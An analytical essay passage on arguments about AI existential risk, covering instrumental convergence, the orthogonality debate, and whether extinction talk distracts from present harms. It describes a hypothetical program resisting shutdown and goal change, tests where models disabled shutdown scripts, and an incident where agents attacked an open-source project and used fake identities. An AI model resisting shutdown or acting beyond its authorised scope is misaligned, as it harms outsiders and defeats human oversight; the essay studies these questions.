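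They disagree about his second thesis, instrumental convergence, which is the fourth step in the case for concern. According to this thesis, almost any final goal gives a system reason to stay switched on, gather resources and protect that goal. A system without ambition may therefore behave as if it were ambitious. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) states that disastrous sub-goals can arise "not from malice but as instrumental steps".

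Suppose a program runs a factory that makes 1,000 paperclips a day. All it does is work out how many paperclips each available plan would yield, on average, over the next 100 days, and carry out the plan with the highest number. The factory's managers intend to switch the program off at the end of day 10.

One plan is for the program to keep making paperclips until it is switched off. A second is to spend day 1 trying to block the off switch, which has a 50% chance of working, and then make paperclips for as long as possible. A third starts the same way, but if the block works, the program spends ten more days getting control of a second factory and then runs both.

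| Plan | If the block works | If it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce until switched off | – | – | 10,000 |
| Block the switch, then produce | 99,000 | 9,000 | 54,000 |
| Block the switch, take a second factory, then produce | 178,000 | 9,000 | 93,500 |

The program carries out the third plan. It doesn't fear being switched off or enjoy owning factories, and nobody gave it the goal of staying on or acquiring factories. Both goals follow from the arithmetic, and they would still follow if the factory made vaccines. Blocking the switch beats obedience whenever it has more than a 1 in 90 chance of working, so the exact chance hardly matters. If, instead of switching the factory off, the managers planned to reprogram it to make staples, the numbers would be the same, so the program would also resist a change of goal.

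The example also shows two unstated assumptions behind the thesis. First, the program has to know that the switch exists and what pressing it does. Deep Blue knew nothing outside the chessboard, which is why Bryson and Kime could safely say that it had no interest in power. Second, the program has to look far enough ahead. If it counted only the paperclips made in the first ten days, obedience would yield 10,000 and blocking the switch 9,000, so it would let the managers switch it off. Instrumental convergence is a tendency with exceptions, and a designer who understood the exceptions could use them.

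Bryson and Kime came close to conceding the main point. They wrote that it is easy to program a system to prefer whatever gives it more power or resources. They mentioned Tierra, an artificial-life system whose programs competed for computer time, and internet worms that had disabled computers around the world by monopolising their processors. They said all this could happen without the programmer or the program intending it, since a worm no more intends to beat other programs than a bomb intends to destroy a city. Their description is fair, and it also fits the kind of system Bostrom fears.

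Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex who had helped draft the principles of robotics, made the same concession within a few sentences. In a 2018 interview with the British Academy Review, she said robots will not take over because they won't be intelligent enough and won't want to, since they "don't want anything" and do what their designers made them to do. She added that, in trying to solve the problems people give them, they might come up with solutions "which don't suit us". The interviewer moved on to the benefits of AI in medicine. Bostrom's worry is that a very capable machine could pursue just such a solution, and it would not need to want anything else to do so.

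Bryson's own statement contains a real example of harm without malice. She said that wherever humans arrived on a new continent, they transformed its wildlife, and that today very few large mammals remain that people don't eat or play with. Most of the people responsible wanted food and land and had nothing against the animals.

### Would a wiser machine change its goal?

Bryson thought people who fear superintelligence imagine the machine as too much like a person, while Vincent Müller and his colleague Michael Cannon thought, in effect, that they don't imagine it as enough like one.

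Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the case for concern to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises but say the argument is invalid because "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the full range of human abilities and more, while the second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill in finding the means to a given goal.

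They then try to repair it by using one meaning throughout. If the machine has general intelligence, they argue, it could reflect on its goals as people do. A person brought up to maximise paperclips could reconsider and stop. If the machine has purely instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see how it becomes dangerous. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human and threatens nobody, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become a threat, it would have to start considering things outside the game, such as its electricity supply.

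In Müller and Cannon's comparison, a foot soldier looks for ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They argued that a machine that can think like the general should also be able to consider whether winning at Go matters. They found it arbitrary that, in the usual stories, an improved AlphaGo can work out that it should kill all humans to improve its chances of winning, but can't work out that some things are more important than Go.

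Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could certainly consider all those thoughts, but that it could only compare its goal with another by the standard of the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which would nearly always be its existing one.

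He does allow for exceptions. In one, a far more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximiser switches goals because doing so now yields more paperclips.

Knowing moral facts might not help either. The machine could correctly conclude that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, but this would change nothing if the Commandments played no part in how it chose its plans. Häggström thinks Müller and Cannon are right only if three disputed philosophical claims are all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them is enough to make it act on them. He doubts they all are, but admits his own argument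 was slightly circular because it assumed that a machine's final goal can stay fixed.

So he treats the matter as uncertain. A reader who gives the three claims together a 50% chance of being true can cut their estimate of the risk from misaligned goals by about half, but the remaining risk is still large. Even if all three claims are true, human survival would depend on what the true morality requires. Bostrom once considered the possibility that it requires turning all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which would probably not be human brains.

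Häggström has the stronger argument about any machine that ranks its plans by a fixed score, like the paperclip factory. It is much less clear that today's AI systems work this way. Language models learned from human writing, and nobody can inspect one and determine its final goal. They might be as inconsistent and as open to persuasion as people. Müller and Cannon ended more cautiously than most critics. They wrote that they could well be wrong, that the stakes made the risk worth investigating, and that merely instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

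### What AI agents did in tests

In 2025 the American group Palisade Research reported that some language models, most often OpenAI's o3, had disabled a script that was about to switch them off before they finished a set of maths problems. This looked just like the factory program's second plan, but the resistance disappeared when two researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with a clearer instruction that shutting down took priority over the task. The models had probably been resolving a conflict between two instructions, so the result is little evidence of whether they would resist an unambiguous order.

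A more serious case came up by accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute tests what AI agents could do in a cyberattack, so it deliberately gives them access to the open internet and turns off some of their safety filters. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models, and Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports unsanctioned behaviour by Anthropic's Claude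 Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI said that no harm resulted.

In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attacked the project. The investigators replayed the scenario with variations. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but remarked more often that they were being tested. In its own assessment, published the same month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

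The incident is good evidence for one part of the case for concern. The testers set a task, but nobody asked for an attack on an outsider or for fake accounts. The agent arrived at both as means to an end. "They do what they are designed to do" doesn't usefully describe that behaviour, unless the phrase covers anything a machine happens to do.

This case also bears on Müller and Cannon's argument. When asked, the model could produce the thought that the attack was harmful, but that thought did not govern what it did. Mythos 5 is not a superintelligence, so Müller and Cannon could reply that a wiser machine would behave better. But this case, at least, fits Häggström's claim that a machine can have moral knowledge without acting on it.

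The incident shows much less about lasting goals. The aim came from the testers, and nothing in the published findings suggests that the agent was trying to survive or to gain power for later use. It may have pursued its task too single-mindedly, or reproduced the habits of human hackers in its training text. It may also have treated everything as an exercise, despite what the investigators told it. Each explanation implies something different about how the next model will behave, and one incident isn't enough to tell which is right. The improvement in newer models is also ambiguous, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may not do so elsewhere.

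Other tests have had better results. In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that they had tested four models for sabotage of AI safety research and found no confirmed cases. Models frequently refused to help, which is a nuisance, but researchers can see an open refusal and respond to it. The result covers only those four models, which were older than the ones in the July incident.

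Neither "tool" nor "person" fits these agents well. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some autonomy while people still set its objectives and constraints. Under this definition, people remain responsible, which is what Bryson cared about most, but a tool may do things its owner did not have in mind.

### Is the danger really people?

Bryson's second claim, which she made with Kime, is that the real dangers of AI are the same as those of factories, advertising, weapons and political systems, namely misuse "through carelessness or malevolence" by whoever controls them.

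Swoboda and colleagues found the same thought in many newspaper comments and reconstructed it as the Argument from Human Frailty. The argument is that AI can threaten human survival only through human failings, such as recklessness, malice or lack of foresight. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the threat, and there are good reasons to reduce them anyway. On this view, there is little need to spend much on studying how a superintelligent machine might take over.

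They accept that many serious risks from AI shrink when people behave better. But they object to the conclusion that research into how a takeover might happen is unnecessary, because somebody has to do that research to know which kinds of carelessness could be fatal.

The first step also has a problem, because separate groups of researchers could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous once someone combined their results. A defender could count the failure to foresee the combination as a human failing too, but that would make the claim trivially true, since every accident with any technology would then come down to human failings. Some failings may also be impossible to correct. Leading experts disagree so widely about the danger from AI that at least some of them must be badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt that anyone can manage it by being careful.

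The AISI incident shows where the argument is right and where it falls short. People switched off the filters and connected the agents to the internet, and Bryson would rightly hold them responsible. But they were specialists in AI risk who misjudged what the agents would do. Better knowledge of the agents would have helped them more than a reminder of their responsibility. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports AISI's conclusion that harm can come both from deliberate misuse and from agents that "take unintended action beyond their authorized scope".

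Bryson's argument confuses who is to blame with what will happen. "All their goals are derived from us" is a good answer to the question of blame, because someone who trains a system and releases it can't plead that it chose its own goals. But it doesn't answer the question of what will happen, because goals that come from us can still have results we didn't want, as King Midas's wish did.

Her argument about remedies was stronger. She was annoyed when Bostrom said in 2018 that people had taken AI safety seriously for only about five years. Engineers had worked on safe software for decades, and in 2001 she had defended a doctoral thesis on building human-like AI systems. She and Kime also gave an example of AI used well, in which a credit card company's program flags a purchase that looks like theft and an employee phones the customer to check. No one goes to jail on the basis of the flag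 alone. They wanted similar precautions, such as audits, for any system that could meaningfully be described as having motives, and they advised people to "neither fear the motives of a system nor trust its common sense".

That arrangement is safe because the program can do very little until a person acts on its output. AI agents that send emails, buy things and run code remove much of that protection. Bryson's engineering advice therefore seems more useful now than when she gave it, though for a reason her theory of the fear does not predict.

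Virginia Dignum holds a similar view of responsibility. Her book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) treats AI systems as artefacts that people design for purposes they choose. She argues that the people and organisations behind a system remain responsible for it however autonomous it becomes, and she wants them to build in accountability and transparency from the start.

Häggström later cited his October 2023 debate with Dignum as a typical case of an AI ethicist whose counterarguments fail on closer inspection, and he went on to look for psychological reasons why such people remain unconvinced. His judgment of his own opponent is weak evidence about who won, but Dignum's published position does not refute his main point. If people are responsible for what AI systems do, they are also responsible for finding out whether a system could escape their control, and the principle of human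 responsibility does not rule that out.

### People who trust the machine too much

The criticism is strongest when it concerns ordinary users rather than superintelligence. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, found that people credited even that simple chatbot with understanding and empathy, which researchers still call the ELIZA effect. Freire and colleagues argue that language models intensify it, because coherent and emotionally expressive text normally comes from a person. They call the result "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. It may happen even to people who know they are talking to a computer.

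They list 21 concerns about treating AI systems as human. Some are about knowledge, since a user who thinks the machine understands may accept its advice as if it came from an expert. Others are about feelings, since the user may come to treat it as a friend. Even everyday grammar encourages the mistake. In the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb makes the program sound like a person who means what they say.

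Bryson anticipated much of this in 2010, when her best example was the Tamagotchi, a toy that needed care like a pet and had already distracted some drivers, causing fatal crashes. She reasoned that people have limited time and attention for relationships, and that a robot would be a tempting substitute because it carries so little risk. People who do something stupid in front of a robot can delete the event from its memory, and they can turn it off when they get tired of it. She allowed that a lonely person might be better off with a robot than with nobody, just as isolated old people are healthier with a dog. But she doubted that any amount of artificial company would help the people who need it without tempting those who don't.

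Her remedy was to make it obvious that a robot is a machine. In her view, robots should not look human where possible, and owners should be able to see the program behind the friendly surface. Under the principles of robotics, designers likewise should not use a deceptive appearance to exploit vulnerable users. Companies have often done the opposite by giving their systems names and voices and having them say "I".

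Bryson did not expect to stop people from talking to their robots. She wrote that some people talk to their plants without harm, because their neighbours and relatives know that plants don't understand and can remind them of this. That safeguard is weaker with chatbots, because the neighbours and relatives may be talking to them too.

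## Did talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The critics wanted people to discuss present harms, such as misplaced trust in chatbots, instead of superintelligence. Their complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction is partly a claim about what people pay attention to, and researchers have begun to test that claim.

### Distraction from what?

In his 2022 article, Floridi wrote that he used to find belief in the singularity merely funny, like wearing a tinfoil hat, but had come to think it "irresponsibly distracting". He called it a "rich-world preoccupation" among people who forget the real evils oppressing humanity. He noted that in 2019, 2.2 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water and 4.2 billion lacked safely managed sanitation, and he thought it immoral to speculate about Hollywood scenarios while people lived like this. He thought climate change,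 not AI, was humanity's biggest existential threat.

These problems have little to do with AI, so Floridi's standard applies to much more than talk of superintelligence. If the lack of clean water makes it immoral to think about machines taking over, it also makes research on biased recruitment software hard to justify. Floridi doesn't draw that conclusion. He ends the article with five tasks for people working on AI, including making it environmentally friendly, sharing the gains from automation, and keeping systems that predict behaviour from undermining people's freedom.

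Critics in 2023 mostly compared extinction with harms from AI itself. On 15 May, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, both professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI with *No need to wait for the future* (2023). They wrote that "dwelling on imagined future catastrophes diverts attention from real ethical dangers". One of their examples was a recruitment program that favours men for computing jobs because it has learned that most computer experts are men. Another was Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, which had to ban answers written by ChatGPT because they looked human but were usually wrong. They also worried about the water and energy that data centres use.

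Two weeks later the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared, and British academics commented on it in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* (2023). Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, pointed to inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance. He said looking for risks that might never exist "distracts from the fundamental problems". Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, was more worried about the erosion of democracy. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, called the warnings from technology companies a "distraction technique" and thought them especially dangerous while governments were still drawing up rules for AI.

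Some of their colleagues disagreed. Maria Liakata, of Queen Mary University of London, said people should discuss and mitigate the risk of extinction, although she gave priority to the misuse of AI. Martyn Thomas, of Gresham College, thought it prudent to treat superintelligence as a threat unless someone could prove it had no way to eliminate humanity.

In June the journal Nature made the same complaint in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It ended by calling narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and asking for serious discussion of "actual risks". As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editorial said that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race to develop AI, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also said that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the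 debate.

Calling something a distraction implies that it matters less than what it distracts from. Mittelstadt and Wachter said so openly, writing that AI was not on a path towards machines that surpass human intelligence, and Sharkey saw no evidence of an existential threat. For anyone who agrees with them, even a small diversion of attention is a waste. But if the danger is real, society ought to give it some attention. The complaint therefore relies heavily on the other arguments against superintelligence and cannot replace them. Its one separate claim is that attention to extinction reduced attention to present harms.

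### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate the debate on AI policy, where they argue for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Politicians aim their legislation at future AI.

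The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect claimed in the distraction argument exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought the success of ChatGPT explained this more simply than talk of extinction did, since it would have increased both investment and fear. Executives are prominent in debates about AI, but they are prominent in other industries too, and in tobacco and energy they usually played the risks down. AI companies also talk about present harms. When Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures in early 2024, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature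 offline. Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the claims behind the distraction argument are "largely unsupported".

One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. This is relevant, but a reader can check their reasoning without trusting them. A more serious problem is that their four effects omit the simplest way a distraction could work. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), an essay by a group of AI researchers, describes it. People and institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a subject that catches on can crowd out others. This could happen without an investment boom or any scheming by companies.

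In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), Huw Price and Matthew Connelly, who was then director of Cambridge's centre on existential risk, replied to the editorial that it was absurd to assume people can't worry about two things at once. But even if a committee's members can worry about both, their meeting time is limited, and discussing one subject leaves less of it for the other.

Häggström treats the question as empirical. If AI ethics and AI safety share a fixed pool of attention, whatever one gains the other loses. But alarm about extinction may also enlarge the pool, by persuading people that the effects of AI in general deserve more thought. In that case

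change for AI ethics = growth of the whole pool − growth of AI safety

and the result can be positive. Suppose a parliament spends ten hours a year on AI, eight of them on present harms. After a wave of alarm it spends 30 hours, half of them on extinction. Present harms now get 15 hours instead of eight, but their share has dropped from 80% to 50%. An ethicist who looks at the share will feel crowded out, while a safety researcher who looks at the hours will wonder what the ethicist is complaining about.

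### Does fear of extinction displace other fears?

Many scholars believed that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms before anyone had measured whether it did. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020. The academics disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, but agreed that the subject drew attention away from the opportunities of AI and from critical and diverse voices. One of them attributed its appeal to the "wonderful stories" in books like Bostrom's, which make it easy to talk about. Chubb and her colleagues noted that they had studied what experts believed, not which stories were circulating.

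The best direct test so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses before each study, so they could not choose them to suit the results.

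The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten all the texts from real news items in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

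Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Study 3 used all three questions.

The headlines about catastrophe raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, on a scale of 1 to 5. If the distraction argument were right about public concern, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of immediate harms. The table compares those ratings with the control group's.

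| Question about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, they could expect three or four to pass by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

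Six of the seven changes are increases, but only one of these is clearly more than chance. The one decrease, in Study 2, runs counter to the paper's title. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted p-value missed the usual significance threshold by only 0.001. Someone who saw only Study 2 could reasonably suspect that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms.

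Study 3 repeated the question with more people, and the rating rose slightly. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely among Americans. But half the participants in Study 2 were British and Study 3 had no British participants, so the replication can't rule out an effect in Britain. The drop in Study 2 was itself small, at less than half a point on a ten-point scale.

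In every group in Study 3, including the one that had just read about catastrophe, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. They thought the two would have about the same impact if they happened, which is surprising because existential harms include extinction. This suggests that few participants took the word "extinction" literally, or that the scale did not go high enough for them to rate it as worse.

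These results are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about attention, because a participant could give both kinds of risk the highest rating, whereas a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Each person also read just five headlines and answered immediately, while the critics were worried about months of coverage. The results don't address Floridi's complaint about water and sanitation, because all the ratings in the table are about AI.

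*Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?* (Friedrich 2023), an earlier and smaller study, had a similar result. It was a survey experiment run as a four-week project for a course on AI governance. Häggström reports that people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to tackling AI ethics problems. A project this short could not settle the question, but it tested the kind of spillover that Häggström's second model predicts.

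### The least persuasive message

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction is poor at holding people's interest, which it ought to be good at if it were crowding out the public's other concerns. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

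Jobs ranked first among the six themes, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most groups. It ranked highest among people aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth.

The researchers believe the risk of extinction is real and want governments to act on it, and they admitted that people in the AI safety community would find the result counterintuitive. They suggested that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They also noted that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the statement on extinction and the British summit of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

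This kind of survey measures only relative appeal, so the message in last place may still persuade some people. The survey also didn't test whether one message weakens another. But its results make it less plausible that talk of extinction distracted much of the general public, who seem never to have paid it much attention. A small number of ministers, funders and journalists could still have become preoccupied with extinction while everyone else worried about their jobs.

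### Money and staff

The few available figures don't show a collapse in funding for work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, an American organisation that campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after that spring's alarm about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, but gave no timetable.

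Swoboda and colleagues report that Google searches on AI ethics and related harms also stayed steady or grew. After adjustment for general interest in AI, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League tended to rise when searches about existential risk rose, but searches for "copyright" tended to fall and those for "AI ethics" fell very slightly. Most other topics showed no clear change. "Copyright" is a poor measure, because people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI.

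Häggström thinks the indicators show quite clearly that AI ethics gained attention and resources during the rest of 2023, but he warns that they can't show why. ChatGPT complicates the question because it made people more interested in everything to do with AI. Measuring a distraction would require comparing 2023 with a hypothetical year in which ChatGPT was just as successful but nobody mentioned extinction. The Algorithmic Justice League might have raised even more that year. Foundations can also take many months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of the 2023 awards before the alarm began.

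The figures come from a few American donors and don't cover European research budgets, although Europeans were among those making the complaint. They also don't cover staff. A talented graduate who works on controlling superintelligence can't spend the same years auditing welfare algorithms, so staffing seems one of the more likely places to find a real trade-off. But many of those graduates might otherwise have worked for AI companies or left the field, and without data on what they would have done, neither side can use them as evidence.

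### Lawmakers' time

The distraction argument is most plausible for lawmakers, because a legislature has limited time. Even so, American politicians kept working on present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that month that putting hypothetical dangers first would shift resources and legislative attention, but she welcomed the order as comprehensive. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

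Swoboda and colleagues add the example of California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024. He vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive. Fear of extinction therefore didn't dictate Californian law, but it may still have drawn some attention away from present harms, since legislators had spent time on the bill that failed.

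The clearest case of diversion is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to play down misinformation, bias or automation, but thought that national governments and existing international bodies could deal with those better. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable, because summits on climate change concentrate on global warming rather than air pollution or habitat loss. But ministers have limited time at a two-day meeting, and most of the time set aside for risks went to subjects connected to extinction.

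International AI conferences focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, according to *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), from the American think tank Brookings. The article supports this shift for now, but also says policymakers need to understand the danger.

The change offers a natural test of the distraction argument. If extinction had been taking time from present harms, lawmakers should have spent more time on those harms once extinction fell down the agenda. They may have done so, or they may have spent the time on something else, such as attracting investment. To find out, researchers would need to count the hours, speeches or clauses on each subject before and after each change. None of the studies described here made such a count, so whether talk of extinction distracted lawmakers remains unproven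 either way.

### Proposals for ending the quarrel

Some academics were trying to reconcile the two camps well before ChatGPT. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, called for researchers to bridge near-term and long-term concerns about AI, and stressed how much the two overlap. In 2023, Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher proposed a way to resolve what they called the battle between short-term and long-term risks.

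Häggström objects to sorting the risks by date. Around 2020, people who worried about superintelligence often expected it to take decades, but by 2024 many leading experts thought it might arrive within ten years. A catastrophe that soon would hardly be "long-term". The main disagreement was also over whether there was reason to expect extinction, not over its date. Mittelstadt and Wachter saw no reason to expect it, so an agreement to respect each other's time horizons would not resolve the dispute.

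A more promising approach is to look for work that serves both sides. Brauner and Chan argued in Time magazine (*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, 2023) that tackling AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction. The Noema essay, which was sceptical about superintelligence, also said that work on present concerns would reduce longer-term risks. Häggström quotes a good example from the American blogger Scott Alexander. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, users had already learned to get round its safeguards and make it produce racist slurs or instructions for cooking methamphetamine. An ethicist would see this as a present harm, and a safety researcher would see it as evidence that a leading company could not control its own system. Alexander argued that the two should be on the same side, because neither would get what they wanted until somebody solved that problem.

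The philosopher Émile Torres has argued against an alliance between AI ethicists and AI safety researchers. Torres thinks that AI safety shares its intellectual roots with the movement to develop AI as fast as possible, and that safety researchers would join the race to superintelligence as soon as they believed they could control it. Häggström concedes that the behavior of the heads of the leading AI companies gives this argument some support, since they endorse safety but race ahead anyway. But many safety researchers now want to slow AI development, and he sees people who want to speed it up as the natural opponents of both groups.

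The most ambitious proposal, from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, changes what counts as an existential risk. Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, from an accumulative one, which could happen without superintelligence. In the accumulative kind, AI causes many smaller disruptions that worsen each other and gradually weaken society, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

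Other writers have described parts of such a process. Price and Connelly suggest that if algorithms designed to keep people hooked on their devices are worsening mental health, every other threat will be harder to deal with. Martyn Thomas imagined AI-generated disinformation tipping a conflict into nuclear war, or persuading enough people to ignore climate change that it became unstoppable. On this view, a researcher who studies disinformation is already working on existential risk, so present harms and extinction are not separate subjects competing for attention.

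In his comment on the 2023 statement, Nello Cristianini said that unemployment, misinformation, digital addiction and discrimination would certainly not lead to the extinction of eight billion people. He is probably right, but Kasirzadeh's idea that such harms could add up is stronger as an account of permanent collapse, which also counts as existential on Bostrom's definition. It still needs evidence that the harms reinforce each other faster than societies can adapt, and critics who found superintelligence too speculative could call this too speculative as well.

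Accepting her idea would not remove every trade-off, either. Swoboda and colleagues point out that someone worried about bias might prioritize cleaning a system's training data, while someone worried about a takeover might think this ineffective. The two camps could agree on independent tests before a company releases a model and still disagree about what the testers should look for.

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners who fear extinction to talk to the public about jobs and children instead, as a tactic. They hope voters will then demand rules that also reduce the risk of extinction. Most of the critics would welcome the change of subject, though perhaps not the aim of reducing that risk.

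## Was the alarm industry hype?

Several critics also asked who profits from talk of extinction, and usually answered that the companies building AI do. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia made this argument five years before ChatGPT was released.

### The firefighter who starts fires

Ganascia (2017), in *Le mythe de la Singularité*, treated the machine takeover as an old story retold in technical language. In a La Réserve Magazine interview about the book, *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, he called it the "ancestral myth of the creature turning against the creator". In The UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he wrote that machines "pose no existential threat to humanity". But he conceded in the same article that in sixty years nothing had either disproved or irrefutably proved AI's founding conjecture, that people can describe every cognitive function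 precisely enough to program it. If that conjecture is still open, "myth" is a strong word for what might follow from it.

Ganascia also made a separate accusation against the companies. *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (Leroux and Larivée, 2025) reports that his book compared the people raising the alarm to a *pompier pyromane*, a firefighter who starts fires. Ganascia suggested motives including a human weakness for excess, publicity for the companies, and political gain.

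Leroux and Larivée, both at the Université de Montréal, call the singularity's promoters "messiahs". They argue that a company has much to gain and little to lose by warning of catastrophe, because if nothing happens, most people will be relieved and nobody will blame it for the false alarm. They compare this with the industry's warnings about the millennium bug. That example supports their argument less than it seems to, since many programs did store years as two digits, and the firms that sold repairs were making money from a real fault.

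Ganascia still held this view in October 2024. In Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?* (2024), he summed up OpenAI head Sam Altman's message as "leave it all to us and we will help you". He accused Altman of hiding his intentions behind a smokescreen and said that Altman himself "is the danger". Similarly, he worried about Elon Musk's plan to put chips in people's heads because Musk would decide what went into them. He said that machines had made extraordinary progress but had no will of their own, and that he had never seen a "non-human mind".

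He wrongly listed Geoffrey Hinton among those who signed the pause letter of March 2023. Hinton signed only the statement on extinction that May. By then he had left his job at Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, which makes him a poor example of an industry figure advertising a product.

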